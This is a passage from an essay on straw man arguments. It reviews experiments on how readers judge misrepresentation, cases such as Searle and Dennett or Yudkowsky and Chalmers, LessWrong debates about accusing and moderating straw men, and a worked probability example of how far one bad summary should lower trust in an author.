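The same dialogues also complicate the result of *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* (Schumann, 2022), which tested whether readers notice that a person who uses a straw man disagrees with the target. Schumann asked 37 people how much Alexandre seemed to agree with Barbara, and another 38 how much he seemed to disagree. The wording made no significant difference, so she combined the two groups on a single scale from 1 to 6, with higher numbers for more agreement.

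Readers scored Alexandre's agreement with Barbara's reason at 4.65 when he paraphrased her fairly and 4.04 when he used a straw man. For her proposal, the scores were 4.65 and 4.42. The differences are statistically reliable, and Schumann concludes that people do notice the disagreement. But even 4.04 is on the "agree" side of the scale, so on average readers thought Alexandre more or less agreed with Barbara when he used a straw man against her.

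Schumann suggests that the high scores may reflect the rhetorical skill of the person using the straw man. A simpler explanation is that some participants may have missed the sarcasm when Alexandre begins by saying "Let's raise the family allowance", and taken him at his word. In that case, the experiment partly measured how well people detect irony in two written sentences, which is a different skill from detecting a straw man.

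### Does it matter whose side uses the straw man?

People reading a political argument usually already have a side. In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) tested whether people are more forgiving of a straw man from their own side. They recruited 20 people through personal networks, all left-wing and strongly interested in politics. Each participant read 30 exchanges in which a left-wing argument received a right-wing reply or the reverse. In 20 of the exchanges, the reply was a straw man. In one of these, a speaker says that we should do more to help refugees fleeing war and persecution, and the other replies that we can't let "anyone and everyone" into the country without background checks.

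Participants rated the quality of each argument from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore their own opinions. Straw men scored lower than other replies whichever side used them, by an average of 0.85 points. The side made about four times as much difference, with left-wing replies scoring 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones on average. A left-wing straw man averaged 6.01, while a right-wing reply without one averaged 3.12.

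The 0.85 is less secure than it looks. The straw men and the other replies were about different topics, so some of the gap may come from the quality of the particular arguments. At least one of the supposedly clean replies is also doubtful. A speaker defends abortion by saying that women have a right to control their own bodies, and adds that parliament is a bunch of old men. The other person replies that parliament has almost equal numbers of men and women, and tells the speaker not to "use the gender card to justify murder". This looks like a weak man, because it corrects the weaker point and doesn't answer the one about women's bodies.

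In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked participants to explain each rating. Participants mentioned the distortion in fewer than half of the straw men, and they were no more likely to mention it when the straw man came from the right. The researchers admit that participants may have noticed distortions they didn't mention. But they point out that someone who has to justify giving a right-wing argument 2 out of 10 has every reason to say that it misrepresents the other speaker. They conclude that people can mark an argument down without being able to say what is wrong with it.

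Participants also did a timed memory task, in which they saw each exchange for about fifteen seconds and then answered a yes-or-no question about it. Whether the argument was left-wing or right-wing made no reliable difference to their memory. They made more mistakes when the question used the distorted version of what the first speaker had said. The straw man may have begun to replace the original in their memories, which is what Stevens fears happened to Susan. But people may simply tend to answer yes to such questions, and the researchers didn't check whether the mistakes were more common after a straw man than after an ordinary reply.

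The study had only 20 participants, all from one side of politics, so its results are weak evidence about people in general, and Seremeta and colleagues don't claim otherwise. If the pattern holds more widely, Ben's supporters at the town meeting would rate his ambulance reply a little lower than an honest objection, but still well above anything Ana said.

### Three experiments on fair and unfair restatement

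The experiments so far compared a straw man with some other reply. Younis also asked whether a critic gains anything by restating an opponent's argument accurately, as Rapoport's rules recommend, compared with not restating it.

All three of Younis's experiments used the same six dialogues about charities. Each one began with a short description of two charities, and the choices came from research on how people give. In one dialogue, for example, one charity has low overheads and does a moderate amount of good with the money, while the other has high overheads and does more good. Speaker A gives two arguments for Charity A. Speaker B then does one of three things:

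1. He restates A's arguments accurately and gives an argument for Charity B.
2. He restates A's arguments inaccurately and gives the same argument for Charity B.
3. He gives the same argument for Charity B without restating anything.

The accurate and inaccurate restatements had the same number of words, so length couldn't explain a difference. Younis first showed the dialogues to 81 people to check that the distortions were noticeable. They rated the accuracy of the distorted versions at 2.54 and the accurate ones at 4.88 on a scale from 1 to 7.

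Younis registered the hypotheses in advance, then recruited a separate group of 200 people for each experiment. Every participant read all six dialogues, two in each version. One group rated Speaker B's trustworthiness on six pairs of adjectives, such as dishonest and honest. Another rated how reasonable B's reply was. The last group rated how much they agreed with the speakers and how persuasive they found them, and said which charity they would choose for a $1,000 donation.

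The table gives the average score when B didn't restate A's arguments, and how much each kind of restatement changed it.

| What participants rated, from 1 to 7 | No restatement | Change with inaccurate restatement | Change with accurate restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of Speaker B | 4.72 | −0.35 | +0.04 |
| Reasonableness of B's reply | 4.75 | −0.67 | +0.07 |
| Agreement and persuasion | 4.12 | +0.03 | +0.17 |
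| Choice of charity (7 = definitely B's) | 3.57 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Only the losses of trust and reasonableness were statistically significant. They were slightly larger when measured against an accurate restatement, at 0.39 for trust and 0.74 for reasonableness. The loss of trust is small and that of reasonableness is moderate.

The reasonableness result covers breaches of the Standpoint Rule, which van Eemeren's group did not test when they studied other fallacies. Younis used the group's rating scale and excluded anyone who had taken a formal course in argumentation theory. The participants still objected to misrepresentation, so the rule seems to match what people without training expect.

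Younis had predicted that misrepresenting A would make B less persuasive, but it made him neither less nor more persuasive. Younis's explanation is that B gave the same argument for his charity every time. Participants may have disapproved of how B treated A but still chosen a charity on the merits. The description of the charities may have helped, since it gave participants facts to decide on before either speaker spoke.

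This doesn't prove that straw men fail to persuade. On the choice of charity, misrepresentation moved participants 0.12 points towards B's side, with a standard error of 0.14. The true effect could plausibly range from a shift of about 0.15 points away from B's side to a shift of about 0.4 points towards it. A shift of 0.4 towards B's side would be as large as the loss of trust.

A bigger problem is that Speaker B misstated A's arguments and moved on to his own without refuting the view he had invented for A. In Ben's ambulance reply, the room nodded because of the refutation. Younis tested misrepresentation without refutation, so the experiments are better evidence about how much misrepresentation hurts a speaker than about how much a complete straw man helps him.

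### Why didn't fair restatement help?

Younis had also predicted that an accurate restatement would earn B more trust than no restatement. It raised trust in him by 0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If Ben wants the meeting to trust him, these results give him a reason not to misstate Ana's view, but no reason to restate it.

One explanation is that B restated A's arguments without answering them. According to reviews of persuasion research that Younis cites, messages that mention opposing arguments without refuting them do no better than messages that ignore the other side, while messages that also refute them are more credible and more persuasive. The participants may have wondered why B repeated A's reasons if he had nothing to say about them. Rapoport and Dennett expect a rebuttal to follow the restatement, so Younis proposes testing that next.

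The restatements may also have fallen short of Dennett's standard. Participants in Younis's pre-test rated the accurate versions 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy, less than a point above "undecided". An audience unsure whether a restatement is accurate has little reason to reward the speaker for it.

Most importantly, the participants were onlookers. Rapoport thought people defend themselves less when they feel understood, but the participants hadn't stated any views of their own for B to understand or misunderstand. Testing the idea properly would mean asking participants for their views, restating those views well or badly, and then arguing with them. The results therefore don't count against Rapoport's advice for a private conversation between Ben and Ana. They bear more directly on what Ben should do in front of an audience, and even there they cover only restatement without rebuttal.

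### What nobody has tested

In the experiments of Younis, Seremeta and Schumann, participants read the original argument immediately before the distortion, which made the straw man about as easy to detect as it could be. A latecomer who hears only Ben, or someone who reads a hostile review of a book they will never open, can't penalize a misrepresentation they have no way of noticing. The penalty found in these experiments probably shrinks as the original gets harder to reach, though nobody in these studies measured this.

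Younis's experiments may have made the distortions even easier to spot, because each participant saw accurate and inaccurate restatements side by side over six dialogues. Younis also chose a mild topic, charities, because people are willing to change their minds about it, and warns that the results may differ on polarising subjects. Political side had a large effect on the ratings in Seremeta and colleagues' study, which suggests that the results would differ.

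All of these researchers tested distortions of a view that somebody had just stated. None of them tested a deliberate weak man or a hollow man, which may well be more effective because listeners can't catch either by comparing the critic's version with an original. They also didn't test Alexander's inoculation effect, which would require showing people a bad argument for a view, refuting it, and giving them a better one some time later. Younis measured opinions straight after each dialogue, so the ratings wouldn't show whether a speaker who loses trust becomes less persuasive later on, or whether a target loses the argument because they have to spend the next ten minutes explaining what they meant.

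None of the experiments tested a steel man either. Younis's accurate restatements were meant to leave A's arguments as strong as they were, so the results can't settle the dispute between Davis and Bensinger about whether to improve an opponent's case. An experiment that could help would give people like Karnofsky three replies to one of their own arguments: one that restates it faithfully, one that improves it and says so, and one that improves it and presents the result as what they meant. If his complaint is typical, they would recognise their argument in the first and resent the third. Their reaction to the second is harder to predict.

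## How much does one uncharitable passage count against a careful essay?

Younis's participants judged each speaker on a few sentences, but an essay may describe dozens of opposing views and get nearly all of them right. Suppose Ben writes ten pages against the Saturday closure. He reports Ana's figures accurately, answers them, and deals fairly with the baker, the cyclists and the council's lawyers. But on page seven he writes that Ana won't be happy until every car is on the scrap heap. A reader who knows Ana sees that this is false, and wonders whether to believe Ben's conclusion and whether to trust what he says about the lawyers.

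Authors and their targets have had this argument over real essays, and in several cases the original texts are available to compare.

### Does the conclusion rest on the passage?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room argument against the view that a computer with the right program would have a mind. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, matching Chinese symbols according to a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he argues that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. One common objection, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rule book and paper does.

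Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's article in their anthology *The Mind's I* and added a commentary defending the systems reply. They said that Searle "casually characterizes" part of the system as "a few slips of paper", and that this offhand comment showed how his image had blinded him. Searle had actually written "bits of paper". In his review of the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, he accused them of fabricating a quotation, repeating it five times and basing their argument on it. He added that any reader could check this because they had reprinted his article in full.

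Dennett apologised in a letter to The New York Review of Books that June. He said the mistake was inadvertent and later printings would correct it, but nothing else in the commentary needed to change, "not so much as a word or comma". He thought "bits of paper" was misleading too, since a person plus some bits of paper doesn't sound very different from a person alone. A fairer comparison, he said, would be a person plus the Library of Congress and its staff. Searle answered that he had made clear the program would fill a very large number of bits of paper, so the commentary had stated the opposite of his view.

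A reader can test Dennett's claim by replacing the misquoted words with the correct ones. The systems reply is unaffected, because the whole might understand what no part understands, whatever Searle called the parts. Searle argued that Hofstadter and Dennett's version of the reply depends on the program's size, but the imagined program is equally large under either phrase. The correction does weaken their remark about Searle's blindness. "A few slips" would show that he was picturing a tiny program, whereas "bits" doesn't specify a number. Dennett could still argue, as he did in his letter, that Searle's actual phrase plays down the program's size, but the misquotation had made the point look like something Searle had said himself. So the correction removes their best evidence about why Searle went wrong without affecting their objection to his argument.

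Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) does less well on the same test. The essay is about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. Some philosophers argue that if zombies are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical. Yudkowsky says the standard term for this position is epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness exists but has no effect on the physical world. He objects that, on this view, consciousness plays no part in causing philosophers to write papers about it. He writes that David Chalmers "furthermore specifies" that consciousness is epiphenomenal.

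Chalmers replied in a comment that he believes zombies are logically possible but does not endorse epiphenomenalism, which is a much easier target. He thinks that the zombie argument leaves three options:

- Epiphenomenalism.
- Interactionism, on which consciousness does affect the physical world.
- Russellian monism, which is roughly the view that consciousness, or something like it, is part of the inner nature of matter.

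He said he certainly didn't favour the first over the others. If Yudkowsky's objections to it worked, they would only narrow the choice to the other two.

Yudkowsky had some grounds for his reading. He quotes a passage in which Chalmers imagines his zombie twin writing chapter after chapter about consciousness and concludes that the explanation of his own claims is "independent of the existence of consciousness". Many readers would take that for epiphenomenalism. But Chalmers had discussed the alternatives in a separate paper, which he mentioned in his comment. Yudkowsky notes that Google's free preview did not include all of Chalmers's book, which suggests he had read only parts of it.

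Even without the sentence about Chalmers, Yudkowsky's essay would have a gap where he moves from the possibility of zombies to epiphenomenalism. He argues that the zombie world has to match ours atom for atom, so if consciousness moves a philosopher's lips in our world, taking it away should change how the lips move. An interactionist could answer that the atoms in the zombie world might make the same movements with nothing pushing them. That would be bizarre, but Yudkowsky himself says that something is logically possible unless it involves a contradiction. He would have to defeat this answer to show that zombies are impossible, though not to refute epiphenomenalism.

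The next day, in *Zombie Responses*, Yudkowsky complained about how philosophers use "conceivable". He wrote that failing to see a contradiction is very different from showing that something is logically possible, so there should be "two different words". He makes a similar mistake with "epiphenomenalism", which he applies both to the view that consciousness is not physical and to the view that it does nothing.

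### The fallacy fallacy

Someone who dislikes Ben's remark about the scrap heap and concludes from it that the council should close the street commits the fallacy fallacy, which is inferring that a claim is false because somebody argued for it badly.

In *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* (2018), Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who concludes from *xy* = *xz* that *y* = *z*. The conclusion is true if *x* is 2 and both *y* and *z* are 3, but false if *x* is 0, *y* is 4 and *z* is 17, since both products are then 0. The step is invalid because it can lead from a truth to a falsehood, even though it sometimes gives the right answer. Yudkowsky adds that good arguments for false conclusions also exist, though they are much rarer. Lord Kelvin had several careful arguments that the Earth was less than a hundred million years old, and they all failed because nobody in his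 day knew about nuclear reactions.

One reader of the essay suggested that when an argument turns out to be bad, you should lower your confidence in its conclusion only by as much as the argument had raised it. If Ben's answer to Ana's figures persuaded you, page seven added nothing, so crossing it out should not change your view. If page seven persuaded you, you should go back to what you thought before reading it, but you still have no new reason to support the closure.

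A bad passage can count slightly against the conclusion itself. Suppose Ben had written the scrap heap passage instead of answering Ana's figures. He has worked hard on the essay and wants to win, so he would probably have used a good answer if he had one. Its absence is weak evidence that no good answer exists, since he may have failed to find one.

Some readers of *Local Validity* thought that Yudkowsky had broken his own rule. He writes that people who accept the science of global warming should still reject a single scorching day as evidence for it. Later he says that people are losing their sense of impartial rules, which he calls "memetic collapse". His illustrations include a potential juror who said he could be fair to one side but not the other, and a judge in a 1962 science fiction novel who simply follows the law and whom the other characters treat as normal. One reader asked how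 Yudkowsky could criticise the argument from one hot day and then argue from "a couple of fictional stories". Another defended him, saying that people may share a belief without setting out all their evidence for it, and that the critic had misunderstood Yudkowsky's reasoning.

The defender had a point, because Yudkowsky uses the novel to illustrate the decline and doesn't say it is his only reason for believing in one. But the critic was right that the essay contains very little evidence for a decline. How much this matters depends on the conclusion. The claim that you can judge a step in an argument without looking at where it leads is true whatever people thought in 1962, but the claim that people used to be more impartial needs evidence, and one novel is very weak evidence. The passage isn't a straw man, since it doesn't misreport anyone, but it shows that a weak passage can undermine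 one of an essay's conclusions and leave another intact.

### "It was only a joke" and "some people do think that"

Ben might say that everyone could tell the scrap heap was a caricature. That defence works for Yudkowsky's *Zombies: The Movie*, a spoof film script in which David Chalmers paces a glass cell and protests that this is "a grotesque distortion of my philosophical views". Nobody would mistake it for a summary of Chalmers's work, and Yudkowsky doesn't offer it as a refutation.

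In *Zombies! Zombies?*, Yudkowsky identifies the position with epiphenomenalism, then adds in brackets that "this is not a strawman" and refers readers to an encyclopedia entry on zombies. He is right that many philosophers, including Chalmers, accept the possibility of zombies. But a reader new to the subject can't tell that this assurance applies to only part of what he has just described.

Ben's remark falls somewhere in between. He answers Ana's actual figures elsewhere, so the scrap heap remark doesn't take the place of a reply and is hardly a fallacy. It could still give a false impression of Ana to readers who don't realise he is exaggerating.

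Another defence is that somebody does hold the view, which Searle used in his exchange with Dennett. In his review he had written, with amazement, that supporters of the systems reply believe the room understands Chinese. Dennett thought this misrepresented the reply, and Searle answered that one of its early inventors had put it to him that way. If so, Searle didn't invent the view, but he had attributed it to the reply's supporters in general, and Dennett doesn't have to defend another person's wording.

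Yudkowsky could say something similar, because some philosophers are epiphenomenalists and the essay replies to them. This would be a good defence if he had named one. A critic who replies to a weaker version of a view has to say whose version it is.

### What the passage costs the target

These defences are mostly about whether the critic's argument still works, but the target's complaint is that people now believe something false about them.

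A false sentence about Ana may do her more harm in a careful essay than in a rant. If Ben had written ten pages of abuse, few readers would believe what he said about her. Because he is fair to the baker and the cyclists, readers have good reason to believe him about Ana too. But a careful author is also more likely to quote the people they discuss, which makes a mistake easier to catch. Hofstadter and Dennett, for example, had printed Searle's article a few pages before they misquoted it.

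Chalmers's correction doesn't seem to have reached everyone. Yudkowsky posted a shorter version of his essay, *Zombies Redacted*, in 2016, and he seems to have kept the line about Chalmers, because a reader quotes it in a comment. Another commenter refers in passing to "the fact that Chalmers happens to be an epiphenomenalist". The commenter may have got this from somewhere else, but a reader of the essay would believe it. The 2008 essay still contains the line, along with a note from December 2019 pointing to the shorter version. Chalmers's denial is in a comment, so someone who reads only the essay won't see it.

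Targets also have to spend time on corrections. Searle gave a paragraph of his review and part of his reply to a few misquoted words about paper. The quarrel continued for more than a decade. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett complained that Searle had not addressed any of his specific criticisms since their 1982 exchange, and quoted Searle asking why Dennett did not face the actual argument. The misquotation added to the quarrel but did not cause all of it, since the two men disagreed deeply about the mind.

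### Who has to prove it?

Zack Davis, who defended steelmanning against Bensinger, has proposed a standard for accusing someone of a straw man. It came out of a 2023 dispute with Duncan Sabien, another LessWrong writer, who had published a list of guidelines for discussion. Under one of them, people should aim for convergence on truth and behave as if the other person is doing the same. In a post criticising this guideline, Davis imagined a man who admits that he isn't treating the other person as a cooperative partner and wants to raise his own status at their expense, and supposed that this man would not be engaging in the "collaborative truth-seeking" that Sabien wanted.

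Sabien replied that the man would not be breaking any of the guidelines. He said the paragraph showed that Davis couldn't pass the Ideological Turing Test for the guidelines and was objecting to a straw man he had made himself. Davis accepted that he couldn't pass the test, but denied that he had to pass it before criticising the guidelines. He pointed out that he had written "I suppose", which marked the sentence as his own interpretation. Two other readers, one of them an administrator of the site, had understood the guideline much the same way. Davis's reading seems plausible, even if it wasn't what Sabien meant.

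Davis distinguishes misunderstanding someone from straw-manning them. An author can credibly say "that isn't what I meant" without proof, because authors know best what they meant. But for Davis, calling something a straw man also accuses the critic of reading badly. He makes this accusation only if he expects onlookers who compare the two texts to agree that "no reasonable reader could walk away with that impression". He is this cautious because readers often misunderstand him when he has written unclearly, and sometimes when the idea itself was confused, and he wants them to feel free to tell him so.

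Davis gives the example of Ozy, a critic who said that Davis wanted to define gender by psychology and objected that this would exclude some women. Davis did not accuse Ozy of straw-manning him. He says that if he had, he would have pointed out that he never proposed such a definition and that his post had already replied to the objection.

Davis also applied the standard to himself. In *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”* (2023), he argues that a list of rules for "rationalist discourse" is as odd as a list of designs for "physicist motors", because every working motor obeys the laws of physics and every discussion that achieves anything does so within the laws of rationality. He was writing mainly about a list by Bensinger, though he mentions Sabien's. A LessWrong moderator later said he thought the post was straw-manning in some way. Davis asked what he had got wrong, then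 searched the post himself for the passages an opposing lawyer would choose.

One of these passages is about "concern trolling", which means pretending to share a group's aims in order to work against them. Bensinger had written that his rule about goodwill has "some overlap" with the rule of thumb that people should by default discuss things as if role-playing being on the same side as those who disagree with them. Davis commented that other communities call this concern trolling and think it is bad. He defends the comment by saying that he was reporting what others would call the behaviour, and that Bensinger needn't accept the name.

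This defence covers most of the passage but not the end of the post, where Davis himself refers to "social norms that call for concern trolling". By then he no longer mentions the other communities or Bensinger's qualifier "some overlap". The label is also doubtful, because a concern troll hides which side he is on, while two people who openly disagree can talk like teammates without deceiving each other. So Davis overstates what Bensinger recommended, but he quoted Bensinger's words earlier, so readers can see the overstatement, and his argument about motors doesn't depend on it.

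Sabien's complaint about the same post is harder to assess because he hasn't explained it in enough detail for anyone else to check. He agreed that "What specifically did it get wrong?" is a reasonable question and said he had an answer. He had been unwilling to give it because Davis had been quick to misread his guidelines in ways he found rude, though Davis had since publicly retracted this. Months later, Sabien was still deciding whether writing out the answer was worth his time.

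Davis had been inclined to reject Sabien's accusation of straw-manning because nobody had proved it, and he thought proof would be easy if it were true. Another commenter pointed out that if a true accusation of straw-manning is often hard to prove, a lack of proof is only weak evidence that the accusation is false. The commenter added that the evidence might be a pattern over many conversations, which no single quotation would show.

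Davis's standard is useful for deciding when to blame someone, but it isn't a good test of whether a summary is accurate. A reasonable person could read the passage Yudkowsky quotes and conclude that Chalmers was an epiphenomenalist, so by Davis's standard Yudkowsky probably did not straw-man him. But Chalmers says he doesn't hold that view, and readers who want to know what he thinks need to know that Yudkowsky's summary is wrong.

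### Should moderators step in?

Later in 2023, LessWrong's moderators and users discussed whether the site should police straw men. A moderator guessed that Sabien was frustrated because readers had upvoted a post that misrepresented him and wouldn't notice the problem unless he pointed it out. The moderator thought Davis's post did straw-man Sabien a little, but that it also contained useful ideas and deserved its upvotes. He didn't want to issue a warning, because moderators lacked the time to do so for every such post, it would discourage Davis and newcomers like him, and the straw-manning wasn't bad enough to justify these drawbacks.

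One user was alarmed that the moderators would even aspire to enforcement. He argued that whether a summary is a straw man is often a disputed question of fact that only open discussion can settle. If moderators ruled on it, he saw no principled reason for them not to rule on other factual disputes. Another user objected to judging people's intentions, which are nearly impossible to know, and suggested describing their behavior instead, such as repeatedly rephrasing arguments in ways the author didn't intend.

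The moderator then suggested something milder. When he noticed a straw man, he could comment, as an ordinary participant, that it looked like one to him. This seems sensible, because onlookers would learn that someone other than the target objected to the summary, and the critic could reply. It would also save the target some work, provided the comment said what was wrong.

An argument from the same period began with one phrase in a long comment. A user had listed "don't ask people for examples of their claims" among various bad proposals, referring to Sabien. When challenged, he said he meant comments that only ask for examples and contribute nothing else. Sabien rejected that version too, saying he had complained about requests for examples only after what felt like a long run of the other person not sharing the work of the discussion. A moderator illustrated the gap between the two versions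 by pointing out that someone who thinks it unhealthy to eat only cereal doesn't necessarily think you shouldn't eat cereal. The user later admitted that his phrase, taken literally, was a straw man, and that he should have said so as soon as someone objected instead of just explaining what he meant. He doubted that the admission would have prevented the long and angry exchange that followed, but it would at least have corrected the record.

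### What does it say about the author's other summaries?

In *Local Validity*, Yudkowsky says he would pay at least 5 percent more for a used car from someone who rejects bad arguments for their own side. He treats the way a person handles one argument as evidence of their general honesty. A reader of Ben's essay can reason the same way about page seven. The remark about Ana makes it more likely that Ben made a mistake about the lawyers, though it doesn't show that he did.

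An uncharitable passage makes it more likely that the author is careless, but how much more likely depends on how many of his summaries the reader has checked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of authors are careful and misstate 2% of the views they describe, and that the other 10% are careless and misstate 20%.

If you check one summary by each of 1,000 authors, 900 careful and 100 careless, about 18 of the careful authors and 20 of the careless ones will have got it wrong. So finding one author's summary wrong lowers the chance that the author is careful from 90% to 18 out of 38, or 47%.

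If we check ten summaries by each author, the chance of finding exactly one mistake is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or about 17%, for a careful author and 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 27%, for a careless one. That gives about 150 careful authors and 27 careless ones with one mistake, so about 85% of the authors in this group are careful. A careless author would usually have made more mistakes, so the nine accurate summaries count in the author's favour.

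The same assumptions also give the chance that the next summary you read will be wrong:

| What the reader has checked | Chance that the author is careful | Chance that the next summary is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 4% |
| One summary, which was wrong | 47% | 11% |
| Ten summaries, one of them wrong | 85% | 5% |
| Ten summaries, none of them wrong | 99% | 2% |

If the only summary you can check is wrong, you should be about three times as suspicious of the next one as you were at the start, though it will probably still be right. If you have checked nine others and found them accurate, one mistake barely matters. Younis's participants trusted a speaker a little less after a misrepresentation, and these figures suggest that some loss of trust is reasonable.

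The calculation assumes that you chose what to check without knowing whether it was wrong. But people usually hear about a bad passage from an annoyed critic who has gone through the whole essay and shown them the worst part. Suppose the critic searched 50 summaries and would have reported any mistake. On the same invented figures, about 64% of careful authors would have made at least one mistake in 50, as would practically all careless authors. So when the critic produces one, the chance that the author is careful falls only from 90% to 85%.

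The calculation also ignores that mistakes tend to cluster. Yudkowsky calls the zombie argument a candidate for "the most deranged idea in all of philosophy". If he misreported Chalmers partly because the view seemed absurd to him, the mistake is stronger evidence against his summaries of other views he finds absurd than against his explanations of mathematics. Similarly, Ben's remark about Ana is more a reason to check what he says about other campaigners than to doubt his account of the lawyers.

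The calculation also gives every mistake the same weight. "A few slips of paper" is a small error in wording, although it changed what Searle seemed to have conceded. Attributing to Chalmers a whole theory he doesn't endorse is a bigger error, and more worrying in an essay largely about him.

How an author responds to correction is further evidence. Dennett admitted the misquotation and arranged for later printings to correct it, though he would not change his argument. That is a reason to expect him to fix other mistakes people point out. If Ana writes to Ben and he removes the line about the scrap heap, his readers can expect the same of him. If the line is still there several years later, they should be more careful about relying on his other summaries, because other people he misdescribed may also have written to him without result.
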